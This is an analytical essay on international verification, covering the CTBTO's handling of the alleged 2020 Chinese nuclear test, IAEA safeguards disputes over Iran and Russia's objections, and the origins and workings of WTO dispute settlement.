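Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organisation first denied detecting anything indicative of an explosion and then announced two events. The two statements are compatible if "consistent with" an explosion means large enough to pass the usual tests for one. But many people who heard only the first statement would have concluded that the network had cleared China, which it wasn't able to do. A technical body can end up giving a verdict through a press release, without any change to its mandate. The wording of 17 February is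 closer to what the treaty requires of the organisation.

NORSAR published its own analysis on 19 February and also found a small signal at 09:18. Liang quotes NORSAR as saying that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they can be for an explosion, but that natural earthquakes can look similar, especially when only one good station records them. NORSAR could not locate the source precisely, and it could not "confirm or refute the allegation that a nuclear test took place".

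China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, urged Washington to renew the nuclear powers' commitment to a moratorium. China has some grounds for suspecting a pretext. President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before accusing China. But a politically motivated accusation can still be true, and Osugi considers the link between the charge and any American test unclear.

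#### How large could it have been?

For magnitude 2.75, the formula gives a yield of 10 to the power of (2.75 − 4.45)/0.75, which is 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5 tonnes. If the explosion took place in a cavity, which muffles the seismic signal, the estimate would be higher. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which put the reduction in signal at a factor of 20 to 40 in rock, and at 70 in the best recorded case, in salt. China's known tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock, so the true yield of a muffled test would be roughly 110 to 220 tonnes, in line with DiNanno's talk of hundreds of tons.

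Other starting points give different answers:

| Basis of the estimate | With no muffling | If rock reduced the signal 20 to 40 times |
|---|---|---|
| The formula above | 5 tonnes | 110–220 tonnes |
| The formula from Physics Today | 28 tonnes | 560–1,120 tonnes |
| NORSAR's range, as Osugi reports it | 3–15 tonnes | 60–600 tonnes |
| The US State Department's figure, as Rombach reports it | 10 tonnes | 200–400 tonnes |

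The calculation extrapolates the formula a long way. *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026), a seismologist's newspaper column, gives magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5 for the Chinese tests of 1990 to 1996. The formula puts the weakest of these at about 4 kilotons, more than 700 times the estimate for 2020. Nobody has published data on a Chinese explosion with a known yield of a few tonnes that could be used to check the formula at the low end. The magnitude of the 2020 event also depends heavily on one station, and an error of 0.3 would change the estimated yield by a factor of 2.5.

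The muffling factor is no more certain. Kitov cites chemical explosions in elongated, tunnel-like cavities that reduced the signal by a factor of only 5 to 10, which would put the event's yield at about 27 to 54 tonnes. The estimate of 110 to 220 tonnes in the first row is based on the assumptions that there was a nuclear test and that a cavity muffled it as much as the academies' figures suggest, so it can't be used as evidence for either.

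Rombach, who leans towards the American view, comes close to using it that way. He argues that 200 to 400 tonnes would be too much for the chemical explosions that states may lawfully use in weapons research, which suggests a nuclear one. But he gets those figures by assuming that the explosion was muffled. If it wasn't, the yield would be his starting figure of 10 tonnes, which is well within the range of ordinary explosives.

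Rombach also argues from the twelve-second gap between the tremors. A cavity left by a blast can produce a second tremor when it collapses, and he thinks the Kazakh station recorded this. The CTBTO's coordinates fit this badly because the two points are about 59 kilometres apart, and a cavity would collapse at the site of the blast. In Osugi's account, both points are also well over 100 kilometres from the test site, whereas Rombach places the event beneath it. Positions based on so little data may be wrong by tens of kilometres, so the coordinates neither rule out a collapse nor support one.

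Analysts also could not use the method that identifies larger explosions. Fyen and Ringdal (1993) compared an earthquake with a Chinese test of May 1992 and found very different surface waves, the slow waves that travel along the top of the crust, although the compressional waves were similar in size. They could not apply the method to an aftershock because waves from the main earthquake hid its surface waves. A magnitude 2.75 event is so weak that any surface waves would be very hard to measure at such distances.

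Kitov reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive technique that looks for close matches to the recorded shape of earlier events. It found 30 candidate events in the region over the three days, 12 of them on 22 June. The standard bulletin listed only one, of magnitude 3.87, which Kitov considers too strong to be the alleged test. Most of the candidates fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which he takes as a hint of mining and other industry. He worked from the date alone and did not tie any of them to the signal at 09:18, and analysts would still have to review them. The results still show that small tremors are common there, so finding one on a particular day is weak evidence of a bomb.

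Other evidence has not settled the matter. Osugi notes that nobody has announced a detection of radioactive material. Kitov points out that gas can seep out through cracks in hard rock, so its absence is some evidence against a test but doesn't rule one out. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the American think tank CSIS, found that images neither support nor disprove the charge. American agencies may have better evidence. According to a Washington Post story relayed by UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban?*, they believe that China conducted a series of very small tests. Yet TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that the State Department's April 2025 compliance report did not mention such tests in China. The seismic data were almost five years old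 by then, so either other evidence arrived later or officials had kept their conclusion secret.

On the public record, the event could have been a small muffled nuclear test, a chemical blast or an earthquake. Rombach also counts it against China that Beijing has offered no convincing alternative explanation and turned down the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the American test site. These are fair complaints about openness, but they are weak evidence that China caused the tremor.

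Even a perfect measurement of the blast would leave a legal question, because a seismometer measures how hard the ground shook, while the legal limit concerns what happened inside the plutonium. The United States holds that the treaty bans any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Liang writes that all the negotiating parties understood it this way, but CSIS describes the limit as more political than technical and notes that the treaty does not define it.

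By September 2026 the United States and China were privately discussing the suspected Chinese tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that the blast imitated the kind of muffled test that China is accused of conducting. Such experiments could supply some of the calibration that the estimates for 2020 lack, at least for American rock.

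### Absent inspectors and silent stations

If the treaty were in force, the United States could demand an explanation from China within 48 hours and then request an inspection. The Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide. Approval needs 30 of its 51 votes, so China could not veto an inspection. But the United States would have to persuade 30 governments to vote openly for one, since an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Up to 40 inspectors, none of them American or Chinese, could then search for 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 days. The council could make a state that abused the procedure pay for the preparations.

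Inspectors would have trouble investigating a signal this faint. An inspection area can't exceed 1,000 square kilometres or stretch more than 50 kilometres in any direction, so the CTBTO's two points, 59 kilometres apart, would not fit inside one. Inspections are also meant for recent events, and nearly six years passed between the tremor and the public accusation. Much of the short-lived radioactive evidence would have decayed by then.

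The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't enter into force without the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, in part because senators doubted that anyone could verify a ban in China and Russia. Those doubts help keep the United States out of the treaty. Inspections might resolve them, but they can't take place until the treaty is in force.

Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Rombach says it did so to put itself on an equal footing with the United States. Russia has nevertheless continued to take part in the technical work. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records a training programme for Russian station operators in Dubna and the renovation of several Russian stations. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia. Floyd confirmed that Russians were among them in an interview with the Russian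 newspaper Kommersant, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026).

A host can do more damage by withholding data than by changing its legal status. On 8 August 2019, an explosion during a weapons test near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five nuclear specialists. In the following days, several Russian stations that sample the air for radioactivity stopped sending data to Vienna. Operators reported communication problems, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said that supplying data was voluntary. Some stations later resumed transmission and sent their missing readings. The stations digitally sign their data, which protects the readings from tampering in transit but does not stop a host from withholding them.

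According to PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, the US State Department made a similar complaint in its 2020 report, which accused China of blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. The station behind the 2026 dispute was in Kazakhstan, where neither the accuser nor the accused controlled it. The main protection a worldwide network offers is that a host can block data from its own stations but not from its neighbours'. This protection works better for large explosions, which many stations record, than for small ones that only the nearest can detect.

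Governments also have leverage over the network because they fund it. Rombach reports that the United States had still not paid its 2026 contribution in August, though he doesn't connect this with Floyd's statements.

The network detected all six North Korean tests, its best-known successes, but these were easier cases because North Korea announced the tests itself. The network has not yet picked up a clear signal of a nuclear explosion that a major power denied, so nobody knows whether such a government would keep sending data afterwards.

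### Software that writes the first draft

Analysts in Vienna start from the automatic lists, so the program that builds the lists influences what they see. In 2009 a group that included the computer scientists Nimar Arora and Stuart Russell began to develop an alternative, called NET-VISA. It is a machine-learning system in the sense that it learns its statistics from years of past bulletins, including how often events of each size happen in each place, how likely each station is to detect them, and how often a station records a pulse that is only noise. The program proposes a set of events, then adds, removes and shifts events and reassigns pulses among them, keeping the changes that make the whole record more probable.

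The method is Bayesian and combines new evidence with a prior, an estimate of how likely something was before the evidence came in. Suppose three stations record pulses whose timing fits a single source in one valley. An event happens there in one minute out of 10,000 and produces such a pattern half the time. Noise produces the pattern in one minute out of a million. The odds in favour of a real event are then 0.00005 to 0.000001, or 50 to 1. In a valley where events are a hundred times rarer, the same pulses give odds of 1 to 2, and the program would probably discard them.

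The prior makes sense for earthquakes, which tend to recur in the same places, but a government hiding a test might choose a quiet place on purpose. NET-VISA allows for this by giving every point on Earth at least a small chance of an event, but it still needs stronger evidence to register an event where few have happened before. Kitov's matching technique has a related weakness, because it needs recordings of earlier events nearby. Liang cites an estimate that such recordings from known test sites could reveal explosions of a few tons, far below the official 500. A state with a well-recorded test site may therefore be easier to catch than one that has never tested or one that moves its tests elsewhere.

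The developers measured NET-VISA against the analysts' own bulletin. In early trials it missed about half as many of the analysts' events as the existing program did. However, this comparison counts a real event as a false alarm if NET-VISA finds it and the analysts missed it. The developers therefore also checked its results against the catalogue of a denser regional network, and some of the extra events turned out to be real. These were nearly all earthquakes and ordinary blasts, so the trials are better evidence of how well NET-VISA finds small events in general than of how well it would find a hidden nuclear test.

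Adopting the program required the consent of the states that use the results. According to the CTBTO's annual report, experts from the signatory states reviewed six presentations on the change in 2025, and their technical working group then accepted NET-VISA's bulletin as the new starting point for analysts. The group also agreed to make that bulletin available to authorised users, so a national data centre can compare the software's draft with the analysts' final version to see which events people added, moved or removed.

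## Mandate and discretion in nuclear safeguards

Each government judges a suspicious tremor for itself, but the IAEA's Board of Governors votes on whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. IAEA inspections are also more intrusive than seismic monitoring, since inspectors have to enter buildings, open containers and ask about old experiments. Until 1991 they mainly checked that nuclear material was where the state had said it was. Since then the agency has also had to judge whether a state is hiding anything. It has far more discretion in making that judgment, and Russia and Iran in particular have objected to how it uses that discretion.

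### Counting uranium

A state under full safeguards declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. For each plant, inspectors take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what they find. A plant that began the year with 300 kg of uranium, received 120 kg and shipped 100 kg should hold 320 kg. If inspectors measure only 318.5 kg, the 1.5 kg difference may come from measurement error or residue in the pipes, or somebody may have taken the material.

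Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power stations and to about 90% for weapons. The agency measures amounts of material against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount with which it can't rule out a state making a bomb. For highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), this is 25 kg of uranium-235.

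*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the agency's estimate that Iran has 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it is at 60%, it contains 440.9 × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. This fits the warning by Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from it. Grossi added that this doesn't mean Iran has a bomb. Iran would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working weapon, and it would probably enrich the uranium further first.

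Inspectors rarely measure everything. Suppose a store holds 200 canisters with 5 kg of uranium-235 in each, and the state has emptied five of them to get one significant quantity. The number of canisters that inspectors must open is approximately

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

where N is the number of canisters, d is the number emptied and β is the chance of missing all of them. For a 90% chance of finding at least one empty canister, inspectors must open 74, but for a 50% chance 26 are enough. The formula can't tell them which probability to aim for. The job is harder if the state takes 125 grams from every canister instead, because inspectors then have to notice a shortfall of only 2.5% in the ones they measure.

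At very large plants, accounts alone are not enough. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1% amounts to 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the agency defines as a significant quantity. The agency therefore also uses seals and cameras. Technicians photograph the scratches inside each traditional metal seal before it is used, so that they can later tell whether anyone has swapped it. Inspectors don't need to measure the contents again unless a seal or camera fails, in which case the agency loses what it calls continuity of knowledge. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths, because a single particle of uranium can reveal how far it was enriched.

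The agency's guidelines call for a monthly check of highly enriched uranium. By November 2026 inspectors had not verified Iran's for about 17 months.

### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

*IAEA Safeguards*, by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, describes how a group within the secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, evaluates each country. The secretariat reports its conclusions on all of them every year. When it finds an inconsistency, it asks the state to explain. If the answers don't satisfy the secretariat, the director general reports to the Board, which can demand action, declare the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. Unlike the Board, the Security Council can impose sanctions.

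Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board can report a state without proving that it diverted material to a weapon. It is enough that the agency is unable to verify that there was no diversion. Without this rule, a state that had diverted material could avoid being reported by keeping inspectors out. But the rule also puts a state that keeps them out for some other reason in the same position.

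The IAEA's Board can report a state to the Security Council by a majority of the votes cast, and abstentions don't count. On 9 September 2026 it reported Iran by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considered further action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. After an earlier referral in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it didn't. The Council suspended the sanctions under a nuclear deal in 2015, and they came back into force in 2025.

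The five states with a veto are also the five that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons, and their safeguards agreements are voluntary. The governments with the most power over the last step therefore run little risk of facing it.

The IAEA's secretariat makes findings and its Board delivers verdicts, but critics often blame "the IAEA" for both. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the agency, separates the two in an interview with Gevorgyan (*IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, 2026). He thinks that the staff must be impartial and that the trouble comes from member states' quarrels. In his account, Western governments on the Board focus on where Iran doesn't cooperate, while Russia and China focus on where it does.

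### What the accounts missed in Iraq and North Korea

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Part of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the agency's inspectors had visited regularly to check declared reactor fuel. They had checked what the procedures of the time required, but those procedures gave them little reason to look in the neighbouring buildings.

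In its statement for 1991, the agency admitted that "non-compliance with agreements could occur without detection by the Agency", particularly at undeclared plants. Hibbs and colleagues argue that the old focus on declared material was a matter of practice, not law, because the standard agreement already covered all the material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities. In February 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency had to verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct.

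In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all of it in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the separation plant, and laboratories used the samples to estimate when the plutonium had been separated. Plutonium from a reactor includes the isotope plutonium-241, which decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the separation took place. About 5% of the isotope decays within one year and about 9% within two. The North Korean samples had several different ages, so the country must have separated plutonium more than once.

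The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium was missing. To find out, the agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected that North Korea was hiding waste from the process. In February 1993 the secretariat showed the Board American satellite photographs of them. North Korea replied that the sites were military and that the agency was acting on a hostile state's intelligence, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board declared it in non-compliance in April. The Security Council then did little more than ask North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had been right to be suspicious, and its evidence came partly from its own laboratories, but it still could not inspect the two sites.

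Measurement can largely settle whether declared material is still in place, but it cannot show that a whole country has no undeclared material, so the agency can report at most that it looked and found no sign of any. The Board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 to let the agency look more widely. A state that signs it gives more information, for example about uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. By August 2020, 145 states without nuclear weapons had signed the protocol or brought it into force. It is voluntary, and Rauf recalls that during about 18 months of negotiation governments cited sovereignty in refusing some of the powers the agency had wanted.

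### Judging a whole state

Since the early 2000s the agency has gradually moved to what it calls the state-level concept, which starts from the country instead of the individual plant. Analysts work out every technically feasible way a state could obtain material for a bomb, then plan how to detect each step. Hibbs and colleagues give the example of a state that has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. It could take uranium from the plant, shape it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor to make plutonium, and extract the plutonium at a second secret site. Traditional inspections could catch the theft from the plant and the misuse of the reactor. To find the workshop and the extraction site, the agency would need other evidence, such as wipe samples from research institutes or scientists' published papers.

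How closely the agency examines a country depends on six factors, including its nuclear industry, the quality of its national accounting system, its cooperation and the agency's past experience there. A country's reactors are documented, but two analysts could easily disagree about how well its government cooperates.

One reason for the change was that the number of plants was growing faster than the inspection budget. Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, writes that governments agreed in principle to reward transparent states with fewer routine inspections.

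The state-level concept changed the meaning of equal treatment. Under the older criteria, similar plants received similar inspections. Under the newer approach, states with the same type of agreement face the same objectives, but the number and kind of inspections can differ. This is fairer in principle, because the same inspections can be more effective in one country than in another. Ten visits a year might catch almost any cheating in a country with one small reactor and miss most of it in a country with several enrichment plants. But the newer approach is also harder for governments to check, because they can count a rival's inspections but can't easily tell how likely those inspections are to catch a violation.

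### Russia's objections

Russia began to press these questions in 2012, and its most persistent complaint concerns intelligence that one state supplies about another. At a symposium in 2014, it warned that governments with their own interests could mislead the agency. In March 2025, Russia's ambassador in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, called such information unreliable and told the secretariat to keep to its technical mandate (*Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation to the International Organizations*, 2025). Russian experts also noticed that senior staff who shaped the new approach had come from laboratories and agencies linked to the US government.

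Rauf, who does not speak for Moscow, describes a similar problem. A state may give the agency intelligence on condition that the accused government doesn't see it, and the agency can't verify the intelligence itself. The accused government then has to answer a charge without seeing the evidence.

The usual reply is that a tip only tells inspectors where to look. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran. Hibbs (2020) recounts in *Iran on the Boil in the IAEA Boardroom* that the agency used information from the archive to request a visit to a location in the suburbs. Iran agreed, inspectors took six samples in February 2019, and laboratories found particles of processed uranium that Iran had never declared. By then the case no longer depended on whether the stolen papers were genuine. Hibbs notes that Russia has also given the agency tips, about South Africa's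 weapons work in the early 1990s and about Iraq in 2002.

This is a good answer to the worry about false accusations, but it doesn't deal with violations that nobody reports. Suppose Arden and Belmar each hide ten nuclear sites. A rival with excellent spies tells the agency about six of Arden's, and nobody tells it about any of Belmar's. If inspectors check every tip and never accuse anyone wrongly, they still miss four of Arden's sites and all ten of Belmar's. The result isn't even-handed, although every finding is true. Ignoring the tips would restore equality only by leaving all twenty sites undetected. A better remedy would be for the agency to develop more sources of its own, such as satellite images, so that its findings depend less on which states have rivals with good spies.

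Russia also argues that the agency singles out Western adversaries. In November 2019 it pointed out that, according to the agency's annual report, Iran was among the states whose declarations might be incomplete, yet only Iran had prompted special meetings of the Board. The secretariat and Western governments answered that Iran's obligation to explain the particles came from its own safeguards agreement. This shows that Iran had to answer, but not that the agency pressed other states as hard. Iran's case may have deserved priority because of the size of its programme and its record of concealment. A published standard for deciding when a case becomes urgent would make that easier to judge.

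Unclear standards of proof caused a similar quarrel over Syria. In 2011 the secretariat concluded that a building destroyed by an Israeli air strike in 2007 was "very likely a nuclear reactor", and the Board referred Syria to the Security Council despite Russian and Chinese opposition. Ulyanov later called the wording shameful and said professionals can only answer guilty, innocent, or "we don't know, investigation will continue". But "very likely" is a normal way to state a technical finding, which is different from a verdict of guilt. Russia's objection to a referral on uncertain evidence was stronger, because the Board had never agreed how likely a violation must be before it refers a state.

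#### Where Russian and American specialists agreed

In 2019 and 2020 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, and CENESS, a Moscow research centre, brought together former officials and nuclear experts from the United States and Russia. Contrary to the organisers' expectations, the participants mostly didn't split along national lines. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), Russians and Americans who had worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) often shared a view that a former government official disputed.

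Grigory Berdennikov, who as Russia's ambassador had put many of Russia's questions about the state-level concept in 2014, co-wrote the joint principles. He and his three co-authors accepted that the agency may analyse any relevant information, including what states give it, provided that it bases its conclusions on its own work. They said the secretariat should describe its evidence thoroughly to the Board and defend it in open discussion, and they wanted to rule out political judgments about a government's intentions. Participants in the wider project also asked for measurable targets for detecting undeclared activity, and some proposed a "safeguards auditor".

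The principles differ from Russia's later official position on one important point, which is what the agency can do when a state isn't applying the Additional Protocol. In March 2025 Ulyanov argued that the agency can't assess whether such a state has undeclared nuclear activities. Under the joint principles, the agency can't conclude that the state has none, but it can still investigate signs of undeclared work and report a lack of cooperation to the Board. The principles' reading seems sounder, since otherwise a state could block questions about uranium particles by declining a voluntary agreement.

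The participants spoke only for themselves, and the organisers wanted to revive cooperation, so the papers can't show what the two governments would have signed. But they suggest that people who know the work could resolve much of the dispute over methods. During the Cold War the two governments had agreed to set their rivalry aside and police their own allies' nuclear behaviour, an understanding that Hibbs considers broken.

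### Contradicting Washington in 2003

In the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States claimed that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, citing aluminium tubes supposedly meant for enrichment machines and documents about an attempt to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that 218 inspections at 141 sites had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived programme. He also said that the Niger documents were not authentic and that the tubes were unlikely to be for enrichment. Hibbs reports that Russian information had supported the agency's doubts, so intelligence from a third party helped to clear Iraq.

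Vice President Dick Cheney said publicly that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began within two weeks. American-led teams later searched Iraq and found no revived programme. In 2005 the United States at first opposed a third term for ElBaradei, but gave way when other governments supported him.

The agency contradicted the United States, which paid about a quarter of its regular budget but could neither remove the agency's head nor make him change the finding. This is strong evidence of the agency's independence. The United States also remained a member. However, the finding did it little harm, because nobody could make it act on what the inspectors had reported.

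Such independence may depend partly on who leads the agency. Rauf says that many people saw ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, as closer to the United States, and that this impression is hard to dispel when some evidence supports it. A leaked 2009 American cable described Amano as firmly on the American side. Rauf thinks the agency has regained its reputation for technical independence under Grossi.

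### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board declared Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The decision followed years of inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites, and ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) attributes it to Iran's lack of cooperation in that inquiry. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) notes, and the United States joined later that month.

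Ulyanov told the Board in September 2025 that Western countries had used the safeguards system for political and then military ends (Ulyanov (2025), in *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russia to the International Organizations*). Rauf rejects the idea that an agency report was the basis for the attack. An operation on that scale takes far longer than a day to prepare, so the resolution can hardly have caused it. The resolution may still have influenced the timing or made the attack easier to justify. An Iranian official comparing the two dates would find it hard to believe they were unconnected.

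In late June Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the law to the agency's failure to condemn the attacks and to concerns about safety. Iran and Grossi agreed in September on steps towards new inspections, but Iran ended the agreement in November 2025 after another critical resolution. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

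The Board responded to the continuing lack of access with two more votes. In June 2026 it called access and information about the stockpile "essential and urgent" (Stephanie Liechtenstein, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). The safeguards agreement uses this phrase for action that the Board can demand without delay, even during a dispute. Twenty-one members voted in favour and ten abstained. The September vote on referral had two more votes in favour and two fewer abstentions. Iran's foreign ministry replied that any "non-compliance" resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks may explain the lack of access since June 2025, but not the Board's original finding, which came before the first strike.

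At the Board meeting of November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". In a joint statement quoted by Murphy, they said the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about the stockpile for a year and a half. They added that, according to Grossi, no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning.

In letters that the agency summarised for the meeting, Iran said it would not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks, but promised to resume full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed. It objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme and asked the agency to keep its own information confidential. In his report, Grossi proposed "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back and expressed growing concern about an enrichment plant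 at Isfahan. Inspectors had been due to see the plant for the first time on the day the June 2025 strikes began. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

### Why Iran keeps inspectors out

Iran accuses the agency of bias. In November 2026 its mission in Vienna charged Grossi with a double standard over attacks on nuclear facilities, according to Press TV's *Iran’s Vienna mission slams Grossi’s ‘selective outrage’ over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026). But distrust of the inspectors is probably not the main reason for the refusal, since it would have led Iran to exclude them everywhere and demand different staff or methods. Instead, Iran let them inspect the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in September 2026, and the conditions in its letters concern threats and secrecy. Its complaint about bias is mostly about what Grossi says when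 nuclear sites are bombed. A body can measure uranium accurately without condemning anyone, although a state under attack may reasonably doubt the impartiality of an official who stays silent.

How other governments use inspectors' findings better explains Iran's conduct. The Board would learn from an inspector's report how much uranium had survived, but the same report might help an attacker find it. Inspections of the Bushehr power plant reveal no such secret, because everyone knows where it is and its reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5%. A state that feared another strike would, much like Iran, open the power plant and close the places where valuable material may have survived. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible".

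A government that feared attack, wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, or wanted something in return for inspections would open Bushehr to inspectors and close the other sites. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran's conduct so far is consistent with all three motives, and it may have more than one.

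A credible guarantee against attack would help to show whether Iran is keeping inspectors out for safety or for some other reason. If Iran received one and still kept them out, its safety argument would be much weaker. The agency can't offer a guarantee itself, because it has no power over how its members use their air forces. Russia has called Iran's demand for a guarantee justified. Western governments answer that safeguards obligations are "not optional", and legally they have a strong case, since a state could otherwise suspend inspections whenever it felt threatened.

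The IAEA has more control over its own secrets. For instance, inspectors could confirm to the Board that the 440.9 kg of enriched uranium was still in place without revealing where Iran kept it. Iran would then have to trust everyone who knew the location not to sell that information for $20 million.

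## Rule-making and the power over appointments at the WTO

At the WTO, judges decide whether a state has broken its obligations, whereas at the IAEA governments vote on it. From 1995 to 2019, no losing government could block the judges' decision. The United States had pressed for an appeal court when governments designed this system, but it later shut that court by blocking appointments, on the ground that the judges had made law without authority.

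### The change of 1995

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed much of world trade from 1948, a panel of experts heard each dispute and wrote a report. The report took effect only if all the member governments agreed to adopt it, so the losing government could block a ruling against itself.

The WTO replaced this arrangement in 1995 and reversed the rule. The Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all the members, now adopts a ruling unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Trade lawyers call this reverse consensus, or negative consensus. Suarez writes in *The Appellate Body Impasse* that the United States wanted an appeal stage because rulings would take effect almost automatically. GATT's members could leave a badly reasoned report unadopted, but after 1995 a separate body had to correct the panels' mistakes.

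### From complaint to retaliation

A Chinese complaint about American clean-energy subsidies shows how the early stages of a WTO dispute work. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, renewable-energy projects earned a bonus tax credit if they used American steel and enough American components. China filed its complaint on 26 March 2024 (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*). A dispute begins with consultations, which give the two governments 60 days to settle before the complainant can ask for a panel. The accused government can refuse the first request but not the second (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). China got its panel that September, and 24 other members reserved the right to take part as third parties.

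A panel normally has three members, who serve for only one case. WTO staff propose names, and the parties are supposed to object only for compelling reasons. If the parties can't agree within 20 days, either one can ask the WTO's director-general to choose the members. Citizens of the two countries can't serve unless both governments consent. In the Chinese case, the panel ruled against the United States on 30 January 2026, 22 months after the complaint.

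Either side may appeal a panel's ruling. The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three of its members hear each appeal. The Dispute Settlement Body appoints members for four years, renewable once, and according to an archived WTO page, they should broadly represent the WTO's membership. Those hearing an appeal can uphold, change or reverse the panel's legal conclusions, but they are not supposed to reopen its factual ones. They have 90 days to finish.

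A government that loses a case gets a reasonable period to change its law. If it doesn't, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs, and the retaliation must be equivalent to the harm. If an illegal tariff in Arden costs Belmar's exporters $40 million a year, Belmar may reduce Arden's trade by up to the same amount. Arbitrators settle disputes over the amount. When the European Union (EU) sought permission to retaliate against the United States in December 2025, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) complained that the arbitrator had calculated only the harm to Spain.

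The WTO remedy applies only to the future, so a government can collect an illegal duty for three years while the case runs, repeal it on the last permitted day, and owe nothing for what it collected.

### How much states used it and how far they obeyed

WTO members filed 573 complaints between 1995 and 2018, according to yearly figures in the *World Trade Organization Annual Report 2019* (2019). That is about 24 a year, with a peak of 50 in 1997. By November 2026 the WTO had numbered 646 disputes, so members had filed only about nine a year since the start of 2019.

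The most powerful members were also the most frequent targets of complaints. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) counts 165 complaints against the United States up to September 2025, 98 against the EU, 53 against China, which joined only in 2001, and 11 against Russia, which joined in 2012. These figures don't measure who breaks the rules most. Comerma points out that governments sue when they expect the political and economic return to justify the cost, so many violations never lead to a complaint.

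Compliance with WTO rulings is hard to score as yes or no, because a state may carry out only part of a ruling. In 2001 the Appellate Body ruled for Japan in a dispute over American duties on hot-rolled steel. The United States corrected its calculation of the duties, but another part of the ruling requires an act of Congress. *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (USTR, 2026) records the 269th addendum to the American status report on the case, in which the United States still promises to confer with Congress.

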